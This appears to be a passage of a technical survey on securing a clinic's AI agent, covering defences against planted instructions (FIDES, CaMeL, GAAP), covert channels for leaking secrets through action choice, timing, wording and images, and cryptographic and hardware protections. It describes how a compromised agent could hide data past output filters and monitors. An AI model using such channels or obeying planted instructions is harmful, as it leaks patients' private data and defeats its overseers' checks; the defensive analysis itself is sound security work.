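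Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of actions, the secret values do not affect what the public can see. The proof does not cover leaks through the agent's choice of actions. For example, if an agent contacts a public service only when a patient is ill, anyone who sees the call learns that the patient is ill, even if the call contains no secret. Costa and colleagues say that closing this gap would essentially require forbidding every publicly visible action after the agent has used a tool that may read a secret. The proof also does not cover leaks through timing or message size.

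The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that use planted instructions. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The last figure slightly overstates the protection. AgentDojo's own scoring gave three successes with the checks on, which the researchers set aside as misjudged. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks write to, which a builder would not know in advance.

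Averaged over the benchmark's four simulated settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks, FIDES completed 50%, and label tracking without the variables completed 42%. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent. Most of the rest came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

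CaMeL fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one model turns the user's request into a Python program, and a separate model, which cannot influence the program's steps, processes the untrusted data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that an interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore cannot add a step. If it changes a payment's recipient, the policy check can refuse the payment.

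According to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's design provides this protection only if the planning model and the request are honest. The paper adds that CaMeL cannot carry out a request such as "complete the task written in this file", because it writes its only program before it opens the file. In the paper's tests with GPT-5, CaMeL completed 64.6% of AgentDojo's tasks with one try at writing the program and 71.0% with up to ten, compared with 80.1% for an unprotected agent. Retries are risky outside a benchmark, because a program that fails halfway may already have sent a payment, and the next attempt could send it again.

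Ma and Schmid measured a much lower completion rate for CaMeL with the weaker gpt-4o-mini. This fits the expectation in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the drop in completion rate from using CaMeL will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Stanley and colleagues built their own system, GAAP, for a stronger attacker who sees everything the model reads and controls everything it writes. This covers a model that a supplier altered before the clinic installed it. The model writes a program that refers to private values by name. GAAP analyses the program to find which private values could reach each outside call, then checks whether the user has permitted that kind of data to go to that recipient. If it finds no decision, it prompts the user and stores the answer. It also logs past disclosures, so if the agent once copied a file into a shared database, GAAP treats later results from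 that database as if they might contain the file.

GAAP guarantees that the attacker learns no private data except what the user has permitted. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the user types directly into a request, or the timing and order of requests. GAAP also doesn't prevent harmful actions that disclose no data. The checks that Stanley and colleagues describe apply to what goes into each outside call, so a program that sends a fixed, harmless message only when a patient is ill would probably pass them and reveal the illness, as it could in FIDES.

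Stanley and colleagues wrote their own leak tests because AgentDojo's attacks concern harmful actions more than privacy. They planted three attacks in a set of 20 tasks, and none of the attacks leaked data through GAAP. An attack that added the user's Social Security number to every tool call succeeded in 75% of tasks against an unprotected agent. Another, which replaced the user's phone number with the Social Security number, got past both of the model-based defences that they compared with GAAP, though it applied to only two of the 20 tasks.

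| System | Model | AgentDojo tasks completed: unprotected | AgentDojo tasks completed: protected | Main gap in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | What the agent's choice of actions reveals |
| CaMeL | GPT-5 | 80% | 65%, or 71% with retries | A dishonest planning model or request |
| GAAP | GPT-5 | 80% | 65% | Data that the user has permitted it to send |

GAAP also interrupted the user 39 times during the 20 tasks, although its stored answers would make interruptions rarer over months of use. Frequent requests weaken human approval as a safeguard. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of the permission requests in Claude Code.

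Labels control who may receive a message that depends on a secret, but they don't limit how much a permitted message contains. If the clinic lets the agent send diagnoses to a hospital for referrals, a compromised agent can send the hospital every diagnosis it has read.

### Two agents and a note between them

Suppose the clinic wants its agent to look up treatment guidelines on the web without revealing anything about its patients. Eisenach and colleagues suggest dividing the work between two agents. A private agent reads the records and has no network access. A public agent can search the web but cannot see any of the clinic's data. The two agents communicate only through notes, and each note from the private agent is text padded to exactly k bytes.

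Let S be the records, M the note, E everything the public agent sends out, and Z the public material that the attacker already knows. Then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

where I is mutual information and H is Shannon entropy. The public agent makes everything it sends from M and Z, so by the data-processing inequality its output reveals no more about the records than the note does. The note cannot reveal more than its own entropy. Since k bytes can take 2^(8k) different values, that entropy is at most 8k bits. An attacker who takes over the public agent and makes it send a million messages still learns at most 8k bits about the records.

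Mutual information measures only the average leak. But a note with a fixed length of k bytes can take at most 2^(8k) forms. Reading it therefore multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try by at most 2^(8k), a gain of at most 8k bits.

The private agent must not be able to vary the length of the note, or it could use the length to send extra information. The count must include every other route between the two agents, such as the timing of notes and any shared files. If the private agent sends ten notes, the limit rises to 80k bits. L3M can create the two agents with the right permissions, but it does not yet limit how much information passes between them.

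A 200-byte note, about two sentences of prose, lets the private agent send 1,600 bits. That is enough for the clinic's signing key, all 500 diagnoses and 28 identity numbers.

Eisenach and colleagues did not measure how the split itself affects task completion, but they tested a related restriction on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with Claude Opus 5 as the model. They took away the agent's shell, which can run arbitrary commands, and left only tools whose effects L3M could either undo or confine in advance. The pass rate fell from 41.7% to 27.0%. Claude Code with no restrictions passed 59.5%, but they had not yet tuned L3M for performance, so the gap between the two products is weak evidence of how much security measures lower the pass rate.

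### Menus and canonical messages

A private agent that picks from a list reveals less than one that writes its own text. In a design that Eisenach and colleagues have not yet built, the public agent offers N options and the private agent replies with the number of its choice. The reply carries at most log2 N bits, however many records the private agent has read. The receiver must already understand the options without help from the private side, because any wording the private agent supplies counts in full toward the information sent.

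The clinic could treat its mail to suppliers this way. The gateway would store 16 fixed texts, such as a request to resend an invoice or a notice that payment will follow on Friday, and the agent would supply only a number from 1 to 16, which carries 4 bits. If an attacker can see where the mail goes, the choice among 50 suppliers can reveal up to 5.6 more bits.

A fixed list of allowed answers also limits how much untrusted content can influence the agent. Eisenach and colleagues describe a program that gives an untrusted web page to a temporary model with no permissions, asks the model one question, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". A hostile page can then pass at most 1.6 bits per question to the main agent, although the answer may still be wrong.

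Pandey and colleagues get a stronger result for tasks that have a right answer. In their routing experiment, a gateway between the sender and the receiver identifies which of the 16 routes a message names and passes on one fixed text for that route, or a rejection if it finds none. The receiver acts exactly as it did before, because it only ever used the route. Each forwarded message has 17 possible forms and so carries at most 4.1 bits, most of which is the route the receiver is supposed to learn. If the sender always names the right route, the message reveals nothing else about the report.

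The sender can therefore leak private data only by making mistakes. Suppose a private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the right route is, and the sender names a wrong route in a share ε of all messages. Even if all its mistakes occur when the bit is 1, they can mark only a share 2ε of those cases. Pandey and colleagues prove that each message then reveals at most 2ε bits about the private bit, even to a receiver that shares a secret code with the sender. Their altered sender named a wrong route in 1.4% of messages, so the limit was 0.028 bits per message. The receiver's accuracy in reading the private bit fell from 100% to 49.95%, about what guessing would give.

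The limit depends on the private bit being evenly balanced, because a rare fact can still leak completely. If one patient in 500 has a rare illness and the agent names a wrong route only for those patients, its error rate is 0.2%, well below the honest sender's 1.1% in the experiment. The researchers prove a weaker limit for private information of any kind, which is 0.163 bits per message at an error rate of 1.4%. This limit is also an average.

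A compromised agent can also leak more by making more mistakes, so the clinic would have to check a sample of messages against the right answers. The method does not help if the recipient needs free text, as a doctor reading a referral letter does.

### Filtering free text

Metere's checkpoint passes free text through a series of filters. It also gives each destination an allowance, and the filters use up part of it when a message appears to contain hidden data.

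| What the filter does | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Cleans up characters | Invisible characters, look-alike letters, hidden reversals of text, signals in the order of fields |
| Searches for known secrets | Messages that contain recognisable credentials or tagged values |
| Estimates how random the text is | Long encoded strings, once the destination's allowance is used up |
| Standardises spacing and punctuation | Signals in the number of spaces or repeated marks |
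| Standardises wording | Signals in synonyms, contractions and the choice of active or passive verbs |
| Rewrites the text with another model | The agent's own phrasing |
| Controls the rate and timing | Signals in the gaps between messages |

The allowance works like a bucket of tokens that refills at a fixed rate. Each suspicious message uses up tokens according to how many hidden bits it might contain, counting up to 6 bits per character of an encoded string. When the bucket is empty, the checkpoint delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

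Metere built encoders and decoders for these tricks and ran each text encoder 20 times. In the default setting, only the character clean-up and the credential search change or block anything. The other filters just record what they would have done, so that the product does not disrupt legitimate mail from the first day. In this setting, signals in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and encoded strings got through in full, though the checkpoint flagged every case. When every filter in the main test was enforcing, the decoders recovered nothing from any text encoder. That test did not include the filter that rewrites messages with another model.

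Those results cover only the encoders that Metere built and do not set an upper limit on how much information a sentence can carry. An agent can reveal whether a patient is ill by asking a supplier to deliver on Tuesday if so and on Thursday if not. Rewriting the request cannot remove this signal without changing its meaning. The estimate of randomness would probably be very low for such a sentence, because it looks ordinary. The sender that Pandey and colleagues built could also adapt to the filter that standardises wording. That filter always gives the same output for the same input, so the sender could run its drafts through a copy of it and choose among the results.

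The clinic should change two details of the design if it uses it against a determined attacker. The allowance applies to each destination separately, so an attacker with two supplier accounts gets two allowances. The clinic needs a limit on the total as well. The checkpoint also lets the original text through if the model that rewrites messages is unavailable, and it should hold the message instead.

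Pictures and sound have room for far more hidden data. Metere's checkpoint rounds the colour values in a picture so that their two lowest bits carry no data, removes sound outside the range of human hearing, and puts batches of pictures into an order that the agent cannot choose. It can limit but not remove signals in a picture's overall brightness, because removing them would make every picture equally bright. With eight permitted levels of brightness, each picture can still carry 3 hidden bits this way. A program the clinic trusts can sign its own pictures, and the checkpoint lets those through unchanged. The clinic's agent has no need to send pictures, so its gateway can refuse them.

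### A daily budget

Suppose the gateway lets the clinic's agent send 200 messages a day, each one a choice from 16 fixed texts. Each choice carries 4 bits, so the agent can leak 800 bits a day. Leaking a 256-bit key takes 64 messages, or about 7.7 hours at an even pace.

If the clinic replaces the key every hour, about 33 bits of each key leak, leaving an attacker about a 1 in 2^223 chance of guessing it in one try. The agent must send its messages at an even pace, because if it could send all 200 in a single hour, it could leak the whole key three times over before the clinic replaced it.

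Hourly replacement suits keys that the clinic controls at both ends, such as one that its own record system uses to check the agent's requests, but not the signing key. Over a month, the same 200 messages a day would carry 24,000 bits, so no realistic limit on the agent's output protects a key that it can read for that long. The signing key should therefore stay in the keystore. The clinic also needs to delete old encryption keys from everywhere the agent can read, or the agent can keep sending them out.

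The budget gives less protection to facts that the clinic cannot replace. The agent can send an identity number in eight messages, which takes just under an hour, and all 500 diagnoses in 125 messages, which takes 15 hours. For these facts, limiting what enters the agent matters more than limiting what it sends. Eisenach and colleagues describe an unbuilt extension of L3M that would count both. For each kind of secret, the runtime would separately total the bytes that have entered the agent and the bytes that the agent has sent since, and the leak could be no larger than the smaller total. If a session opens only one patient's record, containing an identity number and one diagnosis, the agent can leak at most 31 bits about that patient, however many messages it sends.

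The 800-bit figure holds only if the agent controls nothing except which text goes out. If it could also choose the second at which each message leaves within its 7.2-minute slot, it could send another 8.8 bits per message, more than twice what the text carries. It could then leak the whole key in about two and a half hours. The gateway should therefore hold every message until the end of its slot and pad all messages to the same size. The gateway or the keystore should also produce any signatures, so that the agent cannot hide data in their random numbers.

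Metere tried several ways of hiding the timing. Random delays weaken the signal only in proportion to their length. Rounding the sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the signal, and releasing messages at a constant rate removed it. The constant-rate test assumed an agent that tries to send faster than the gateway releases messages, but an agent can also signal by leaving a slot empty.

Metere accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by sending or not sending. With slots, it can do this in every slot, so even if the clinic's gateway allowed only a single fixed text, 200 slots would still carry up to 200 bits a day. With 16 texts, silence adds little because it is a seventeenth option, which raises the daily maximum from 800 bits to 817.

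The gateway can eliminate that signal by filling empty slots with dummy messages. If the agent has 40 real messages a day, a schedule of 200 slots needs 160 dummies. This works when the recipient is a program that can discard the dummies. Suppliers and patients would not accept 160 blank e-mails a day, so for mail to people the clinic has to count an empty slot as one of the agent's options and choose how many slots to allow.

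| Slots per day | Average wait for a single message | Most the agent can leak per day | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.6 minutes | 817 bits | 7.6 hours |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 163 bits | 38 hours |
| 8 | 90 minutes | 33 bits | 8 days |

The waiting times assume that no other message is in the queue. If the agent has 25 appointment reminders to send at eight in the morning, the schedule with 200 slots takes three hours to send them all, and the schedule with 40 slots takes 15 hours. Metere gives this delay as the reason for leaving constant-rate release out of the default settings. The clinic can avoid some of the delay by having an ordinary program, one that never reads diagnoses, send the reminders from the appointment calendar. The agent then makes no choices about those messages, so they use none of its budget.

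## Hiding secrets from the host with cryptography

A limit on outgoing messages does not protect secrets from the hosting company. An ordinary program cannot hide a key from the machine that runs it, because the key must be in memory whenever the program signs. Scattering pieces of the key through memory only delays a host that can pause the program after every instruction and copy its memory. Even without finding the key, the host can copy the whole program and run the copy, which will sign whatever the original would have signed.

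Cryptography helps only where the host can do its work without ever holding the secret in a usable form.

### Mobile agents and encrypted functions

Researchers faced this problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that moved from server to server on their owner's behalf, for example to compare air fares and buy the cheapest ticket. Every server the agent visited could read its spending limit and the key it would use to sign the purchase. Most researchers believed only tamper-resistant hardware could keep an agent's computation private.

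A 1998 proposal challenged this belief for programs that compute polynomials. It uses encryption that lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by a known one, without decrypting anything. Suppose the owner wants a server to compute a·x + b, where x is the server's own input and a and b are secret. The owner sends a and b encrypted. The server multiplies the encrypted a by x, adds the encrypted b and returns the result, which only the owner can decrypt. The proposal also described how an agent could sign its output by combining the signing operation with the function that produces the message. The server can then get signatures on that function's results, but cannot separate out the signing operation and use it on other messages.

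Algesheimer, Cachin and colleagues (2001) pointed out in *Cryptographic security for mobile code* that this approach works only if the owner alone learns the result and the server learns nothing. An agent that has to act on the spot, for example by telling an airline's server whether it accepts a fare, must reveal its decision to the host.

### What obfuscation can hide

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is unintelligible. Under the strongest definition, the rewritten program is a "virtual black box", meaning that anyone who can efficiently compute something from its code could also compute it by sending the program inputs and reading the outputs. With such an obfuscator, the clinic could give the host a program that contains the signing key and signs only payments of up to $2,000 to registered suppliers. The host could run the program but not extract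 the key.

In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can ensure, for every program, that having the code reveals no more than being able to run it on chosen inputs. The proof, in outline, uses programs that each contain a secret and two long random strings, A and B. Each program returns B when given A, and outputs its secret when given any program that does the same. An attacker who has a copy of the program, however scrambled, can feed the copy to itself and get the secret. Someone who can only send inputs has no such program to send and cannot guess the strings. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time and needs to hide only one bit.

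Barak and colleagues also built signature schemes that meet the standard definition of security but whose keys anyone can compute from any program that signs with them. They call their counterexamples somewhat contrived, and the proof does not show that the clinic's ordinary signing program is impossible to protect. But a vendor who promises to hide keys in any software cannot keep that promise, and a narrower promise needs its own proof.

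Cryptographers have since worked with a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that no efficient attacker can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) restates the known result that an efficient obfuscator of this kind is also the best possible, meaning its output reveals no more than any other program of similar size with the same behaviour. Obfuscating a signing program therefore hides the key if any such program could sign without revealing it. In the contrived schemes, every signing program reveals the key, so obfuscation cannot help.

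For a long time, the practical obstacle to obfuscation was the size of the resulting programs. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, one early line of constructions produced programs whose size grew as nearly the eleventh power of the original's, later improved to the fifth power. At the fifth power, a program of 1,000 logic gates grows to about 10^15, before constant factors. With newer constructions, the size grows almost in proportion to the original program and to the length of a proof that the two versions behave alike. But even a perfect obfuscator would let the host run the program as often as it likes.

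### A host that runs the agent again

Suppose the clinic limits each session of its agent to leaking at most 10 bits. The host saves the agent's complete state before the session, runs the session and records the output. It then restores the saved state and runs the session again with a different input. The agent has no memory of the earlier run, so it can leak another 10 bits. Leaked bits add up over runs as they do over messages, so 1,000 runs raise the bound from 10 bits to 10,000, and 26 runs are enough to leak the 256-bit signing key.

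The host can also get around any limit on attempts by restoring a saved state. If a program accepts an identity number as a password and locks after ten wrong tries, the host can restore an earlier state after the ninth and keep guessing.

A host that reruns the agent from a saved state must change something between runs to get a different output, because a program given the same inputs and random numbers produces the same output. This is easy for a host that supplies every message, the time of day and often the random numbers. A counter in the agent's files doesn't prevent reruns, since the host restores it along with everything else. Encrypting and signing the saved state doesn't prevent them either, because the old state is also validly encrypted and signed. The count has to be kept somewhere the host cannot rewind, such as on another organisation's computer or in a hardware counter that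 only goes up.

Algesheimer and colleagues concluded that securing an agent's code requires minimal trust in a third party whenever the host receives some of the output. For example, a travelling agent might carry a secret maximum price of up to $10,000 and tell a shop whether it will buy. If the shop can rerun the agent at different prices, it can find the limit to the cent in 20 runs by binary search. Encrypting the program doesn't prevent this, because the shop is supposed to see the answer, so a third party has to ensure that it sees only one.

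Their approach gives this job to an independent service that can work for many owners, using a scrambled circuit:

1. The owner turns the agent's decision rule into a scrambled circuit. For every bit of the shop's input, the owner creates two random keys, one standing for 0 and the other for 1.
2. The owner encrypts all the keys so that only the service can decrypt them, and sends them to the shop with the circuit.
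3. For each bit of its price, the shop sends the service the matching encrypted key. The service decrypts one key per bit and refuses any further request for that circuit.
4. With one key per bit, the shop can run the circuit on that price and on no other.

The service handles only random-looking keys, so it learns nothing about the decision rule. But if the service colludes with the shop and decrypts both keys for every bit, the shop can again try every price.

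### Running a model on encrypted prompts

Fully homomorphic encryption extends the 1998 idea from simple polynomials to general computation. The clinic encrypts a prompt, the host runs a language model on it without decrypting it, and the clinic decrypts the answer with a key that never leaves its office. Most such systems use a scheme called CKKS, which supports only additions, multiplications and shifts of data, so engineers approximate the model's other functions with polynomials. Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted data's capacity for further multiplications, and a slow operation called bootstrapping restores it.

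Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, state that the host still learns the model and its weights, the length of the prompt and the running time. They assume that the host follows the protocol while studying everything it sees, and that a well-studied lattice problem is hard. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, note that every system with bootstrapping must also assume that it is safe to publish the secret key encrypted under itself.

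Homomorphic encryption by itself keeps the prompt secret but does not show that the host ran the model. The host gains nothing by running the computation again, since it gets only more encrypted data. However, it can encrypt a message of its own choosing and return that as the answer. The clinic would then decrypt an instruction to pay the wrong supplier without noticing anything odd.

Agents are harder to protect this way because somebody has to decrypt each tool call before the tool can run. A known attack on approximate schemes such as CKKS recovers the secret key from decrypted results. Kanpak and Unat avoid this attack because their client never returns decrypted results to the server. If the clinic decrypts a tool call and sends it back for the rented server to carry out, it loses this protection and needs a variant of the scheme that adds noise to each result before releasing it.

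Encrypted inference has become faster quickly. Fan and colleagues processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, in 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100, 25.3 seconds on eight, and 21.6 seconds on eight workstation cards. These times cover reading the prompt, which is about a hundred words, and producing the first token of a reply.

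Generating the rest of the reply is harder, because the host must choose each token and feed it back into the model without learning what it is. Kanpak and Unat did this for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on one H100. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and generating each new token took 544, so a 100-token reply would take about 16 hours. Letting the client decrypt and choose each token saved the server only 2.2% of its time. For Llama-3-8B with 32 tokens of context, their formula gives 26 minutes of bootstrapping per new token.

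### Splitting the work between servers

Secure multi-party computation divides a secret among several servers instead of encrypting it for one. To hide a patient's identity number, the clinic can pick a random nine-digit number r, give r to server A, and give server B the identity number minus r, wrapping around at one billion. Each server holds a uniformly random number, so neither can learn anything from its share, whatever its computing power. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds its shares of them. Multiplying takes random numbers prepared beforehand and an exchange of messages, and the nonlinear steps in a language model take many such exchanges.

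The guarantee fails if the servers pool their shares, and most systems also assume that each server follows the protocol. Renting from two companies prevents pooling only if no single attacker can enter both accounts, so a clinic that keeps both passwords on one laptop gains very little. The servers also see the prompt's length unless the clinic pads the prompt.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems that run models on encrypted or divided data. The largest ordinary model that any of them fully protected has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while open models have passed a trillion. The audit also projected the published overheads to a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes tens of milliseconds per token without protection.

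| Method | Published time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected time per token, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers, with keys from a trusted dealer | 23 to 38 seconds, not counting key delivery | 2 minutes |
| Three servers | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Two parties, combining shares with homomorphic encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption alone, one request | 28 minutes | 4 hours |

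The rows come from different hardware and networks, so comparisons between them are rough. The last row is already out of date for small models, because You and colleagues achieved 94.5 seconds on a single processor. The system in the fastest row needs the dealer to deliver 255 to 419 gigabytes of fresh keys for every token. At 23 seconds a token, a 300-token referral letter would take nearly two hours and use more than 76 terabytes of keys.

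Small models are more practical. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that one pass through BERT-large, a text-analysis model from 2018, takes three seconds on two servers with one graphics processor each and requires 37 gigabytes of keys. That speed would be enough for a clinic to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine without showing them to either server, but the clinic would need servers that run the protocol. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that every cryptographic method of this kind requires the model's provider to take part, so a customer who buys access to a commercial model cannot add it alone.

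### Disguised numbers

An alternative that takes less computation is to disguise sensitive numbers before sending a prompt, such as by multiplying them by a secret factor, and then reverse the change in the answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four such disguises in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, using made-up firms that ask a cloud model about prices and costs. The simulated provider knew how each disguise worked and had general statistics for the firm's industry, but not the secret settings. The provider succeeded if it estimated a firm's profit margin to within five percentage points.

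When the provider saw a single prompt, its success rate against three of the four disguises was at most 4.4 percentage points higher than with industry statistics alone. The fourth disguise multiplied all prices and costs by the same factor, which exposed every margin because the ratio of price to cost stayed the same. But firms ask about the same numbers repeatedly. The provider's success rate against a disguise that replaces each number with another while keeping their order rose from 25.0% to 59.4% after 16 linked prompts, even though each prompt used a new secret mapping.

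Using a new secret mapping for each prompt made the leak worse. The share of margins the same attacker recovered was 29.4 percentage points lower when the firm reused one mapping, because repeated prompts then showed the same disguised values. When the mapping changes, each prompt gives the attacker another independent reading of the same number, and the attacker can combine the readings.

Li and colleagues calculate this for random scaling factors. If each factor lies between 0.1 and 10, one disguised price narrows the real price to a range whose top is 100 times its bottom. After n prompts, the expected width of the range on a logarithmic scale is 2·ln(100)/(n + 1), so after 16 prompts the top is about 1.7 times the bottom. Proper encryption does not have this weakness, because an efficient attacker learns nothing useful about the number from its outputs, even by combining many of them.

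The measurements come from synthetic firms, since real firms don't publish their costs, and the order-preserving disguise is a reconstruction of a published idea. The warning still applies strongly to agents, because an agent's runtime usually resends the context at every step. A single task can therefore produce 16 linked prompts.

### Encrypting what agents pass to one another

The clinic can also encrypt data whenever one agent passes it to another, an option between running a whole model on encrypted data and disguising a few numbers. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surrounds a database agent with a wrapper, an ordinary program that the model cannot influence. Its security definition lets the attacker control everything the model outputs, but assumes that the wrapper works correctly.

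Each value in the database has a policy that names who may read it. The wrapper uses identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as "clinic doctors", can serve as a public key, and a key authority gives the matching decryption key only to people who qualify. When the agent fetches a value, the wrapper encrypts it under that value's policy. For a result calculated from several values, the wrapper combines their policies, as in information-flow labeling, but enforces the combined policy by encryption.

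This rule prevents conditional questions from revealing secrets. A supplier might ask the agent for one invoice total if a patient is ill and another if not. The supplier is allowed to read both totals, so seeing which one arrives would reveal the diagnosis. AgentCrypt treats the answer as dependent on the diagnosis too, so the supplier cannot decrypt it.

Privacy held in all 914 test scenarios, and the agents completed the task correctly in about 84%. Weighted by the number of scenarios, they were correct in about 96% of those where the only problem was their own mistakes and about 63% of those with deliberate attacks. In the 12 cases modelled on real data thefts, they completed no task correctly. The perfect privacy score follows from the design, provided that somebody has labelled every sensitive value correctly. If a label is missing, the system stops with an error, but a wrong label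 would release the value to the wrong people.

In its standard form, AgentCrypt computes on unencrypted data, so whoever operates the database agent's machine can read everything. This form would suit a clinic that keeps its records and the wrapper on its own computer and uses a rented server only to pass messages along, because the server would see only encrypted values. For a database on an untrusted machine, Karthikeyan and colleagues offer the option of homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. Sorting 50 encrypted values took about 150 seconds on a small cloud server. That is slow, but running a language model on encrypted data would take far more computation.

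### Two signers out of three

A signing key is easier to protect than a diagnosis, because signing is a short, fixed calculation that several machines can do together. In a threshold scheme, each of n machines holds a share of the key, and any t of them, but no fewer, can sign together. *Crossroads* (2026) uses the standard security requirement that an attacker who controls t − 1 signers still cannot forge a signature. Its signers also create the key jointly, so no single machine ever holds the whole key.

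The clinic could split its signing key into three shares, any two of which are enough to recover it, and place one each on its rented server, an approval service at another company and the bookkeeper's own device. Let s be the signing key and let a be a random number, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. The shares are s + a, s + 2a and s + 3a. An attacker who captures the rented server learns s + a, but every possible key fits that share with exactly one value of a, so the share reveals nothing about the key. With two shares, the attacker could compute the key, for example as 2(s + a) − (s + 2a).

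The signers never reconstruct the key s. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the part that depends on the key is r + c·s, where r is random and c is a hash of the message and some public values. The server sends r1 + 2c(s + a) and the approval service sends r2 − c(s + 2a), where r1 and r2 are random numbers that hide the shares. The sum is r1 + r2 + c·s, which the bank checks like any other Schnorr signature. Practical protocols add a step that stops either signer from choosing its random number after seeing the other's contribution.

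Two-of-three signing adds a few messages per signature, whatever model the agent uses. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) adds that enough signers must be online, so an attacker who cannot steal anything may still block payments by cutting one off. The spare signer reduces this risk. If each signer is independently reachable 99% of the time, at least two of three are reachable 99.97% of the time, compared with 98% when there are only two signers and both are required.

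An attacker who controls the rented server can still ask another signer to help sign a fraudulent payment. If the approval service signs every correctly formatted request, the attacker gets the payment without learning the key. This is the confused-deputy problem that Sambrook and Sovio studied in hardware keystores. Suppose each of the clinic's three machines has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that two are compromised is about 0.03%, but if the approval service signs every correctly formatted request, the attacker needs only the rented server, and the chance is 1%.

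The co-signer therefore has to check each request against information the agent cannot change, such as the document hashes the bookkeeper registered and the co-signer's own supplier list and running total. Restoring a saved copy of the agent does not reset that total, because it is stored outside the rented server. With a cap of $5,000 a day, an attacker who controls the server for a two-day weekend gets at most $10,000. The attacker can also choose which co-signer to ask, so the bookkeeper's device must apply the same checks, and the two co-signers must share one total or split the cap between them.

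Share refresh protects the key against an attacker who captures different machines at different times. The signers jointly choose a new random number b that none of them knows, and add b, 2b and 3b to the three shares. The key and the bank's record of it stay the same, so no new registration is needed. If an attacker took the server's share in March and the approval service's refreshed share in April, combining them would give 2(s + a) − (s + 2a + 2b) = s − 2b, which reveals nothing about s. The signers must delete their old shares everywhere, including backups, because any two shares from the same period still yield the key.

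## Protecting the agent with isolated hardware

Cryptography can hide the clinic's signing key from the hosting company, but it is too slow to hide the diagnoses that the agent reads when it writes a referral letter. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets an unmodified model process unencrypted text on a rented server while the processor blocks the server's operator from accessing it, but the clinic has to trust the processor's maker. Researchers published at least eight attacks on such hardware in 2025 and 2026.

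### How a TEE shields memory

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates the roles of the cloud provider, who runs the chip, the chip's maker, who secures it, and the customer, who controls the data. Intel's oldest design for servers and desktops, SGX, protects part of one program. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect a whole virtual machine, which suits agents better because the agent's runtime and tools can run there unchanged.

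On the clinic's server, the protection works like this:

1. The hosting company's hypervisor creates the virtual machine and assigns it some of the server's memory.
2. The processor and its built-in software, the firmware, record which blocks of memory belong to the virtual machine. AMD keeps this record in a list called the Reverse Map Table.
3. If the hypervisor tries to change one of those blocks, the processor consults the record and blocks the change. If the hypervisor reads one, it gets encrypted data at most.
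4. An encryption engine inside the processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. Somebody who taps the modules sees only encrypted data.

The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs. It also usually supplies the disk and the network connection, so the virtual machine has to encrypt everything it stores or sends.

### Releasing a secret only to the expected software

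The clinic should not send patient records to the rented server until it knows that the right software is running there inside a genuine TEE. Attestation provides the evidence. The clinic first computes a hash of the software it wants to run, including the start-up settings. This hash is the software's measurement. The clinic then releases its secrets in six steps:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes the measurement of what the host actually loaded.
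2. A checking program on the clinic's own computer sends the virtual machine a new random number.
3. The virtual machine creates a key pair in its protected memory and asks the hardware for a report. The report contains the measurement, the firmware version, the random number and a hash of the public key.
4. The hardware signs the report with a key that derives from a secret inside the chip. Certificates from the chip's maker show that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
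5. The checking program verifies the signature and the certificates, and compares the random number, the firmware version and the measurement with what it expects.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the mail token and the day's patient records with the virtual machine's public key.

If the host changes one line of the software, the measurement changes and the clinic releases nothing. The random number stops the host from reusing an old report. Including the public key stops the host from using another machine's genuine report to collect the secrets itself.

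A correct measurement shows only how the machine started. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) states that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest or that the measured software remains uncompromised. If an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice after it starts, a later report will still show the same measurement. Arm's design also lets software add measurements while it runs, but a compromised program can add none. The hash is useless unless somebody has reviewed the software it identifies.

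### What existing systems protect

Forough and colleagues compared seven systems that use TEEs for language models or agents, and recorded which threats each one addresses directly.

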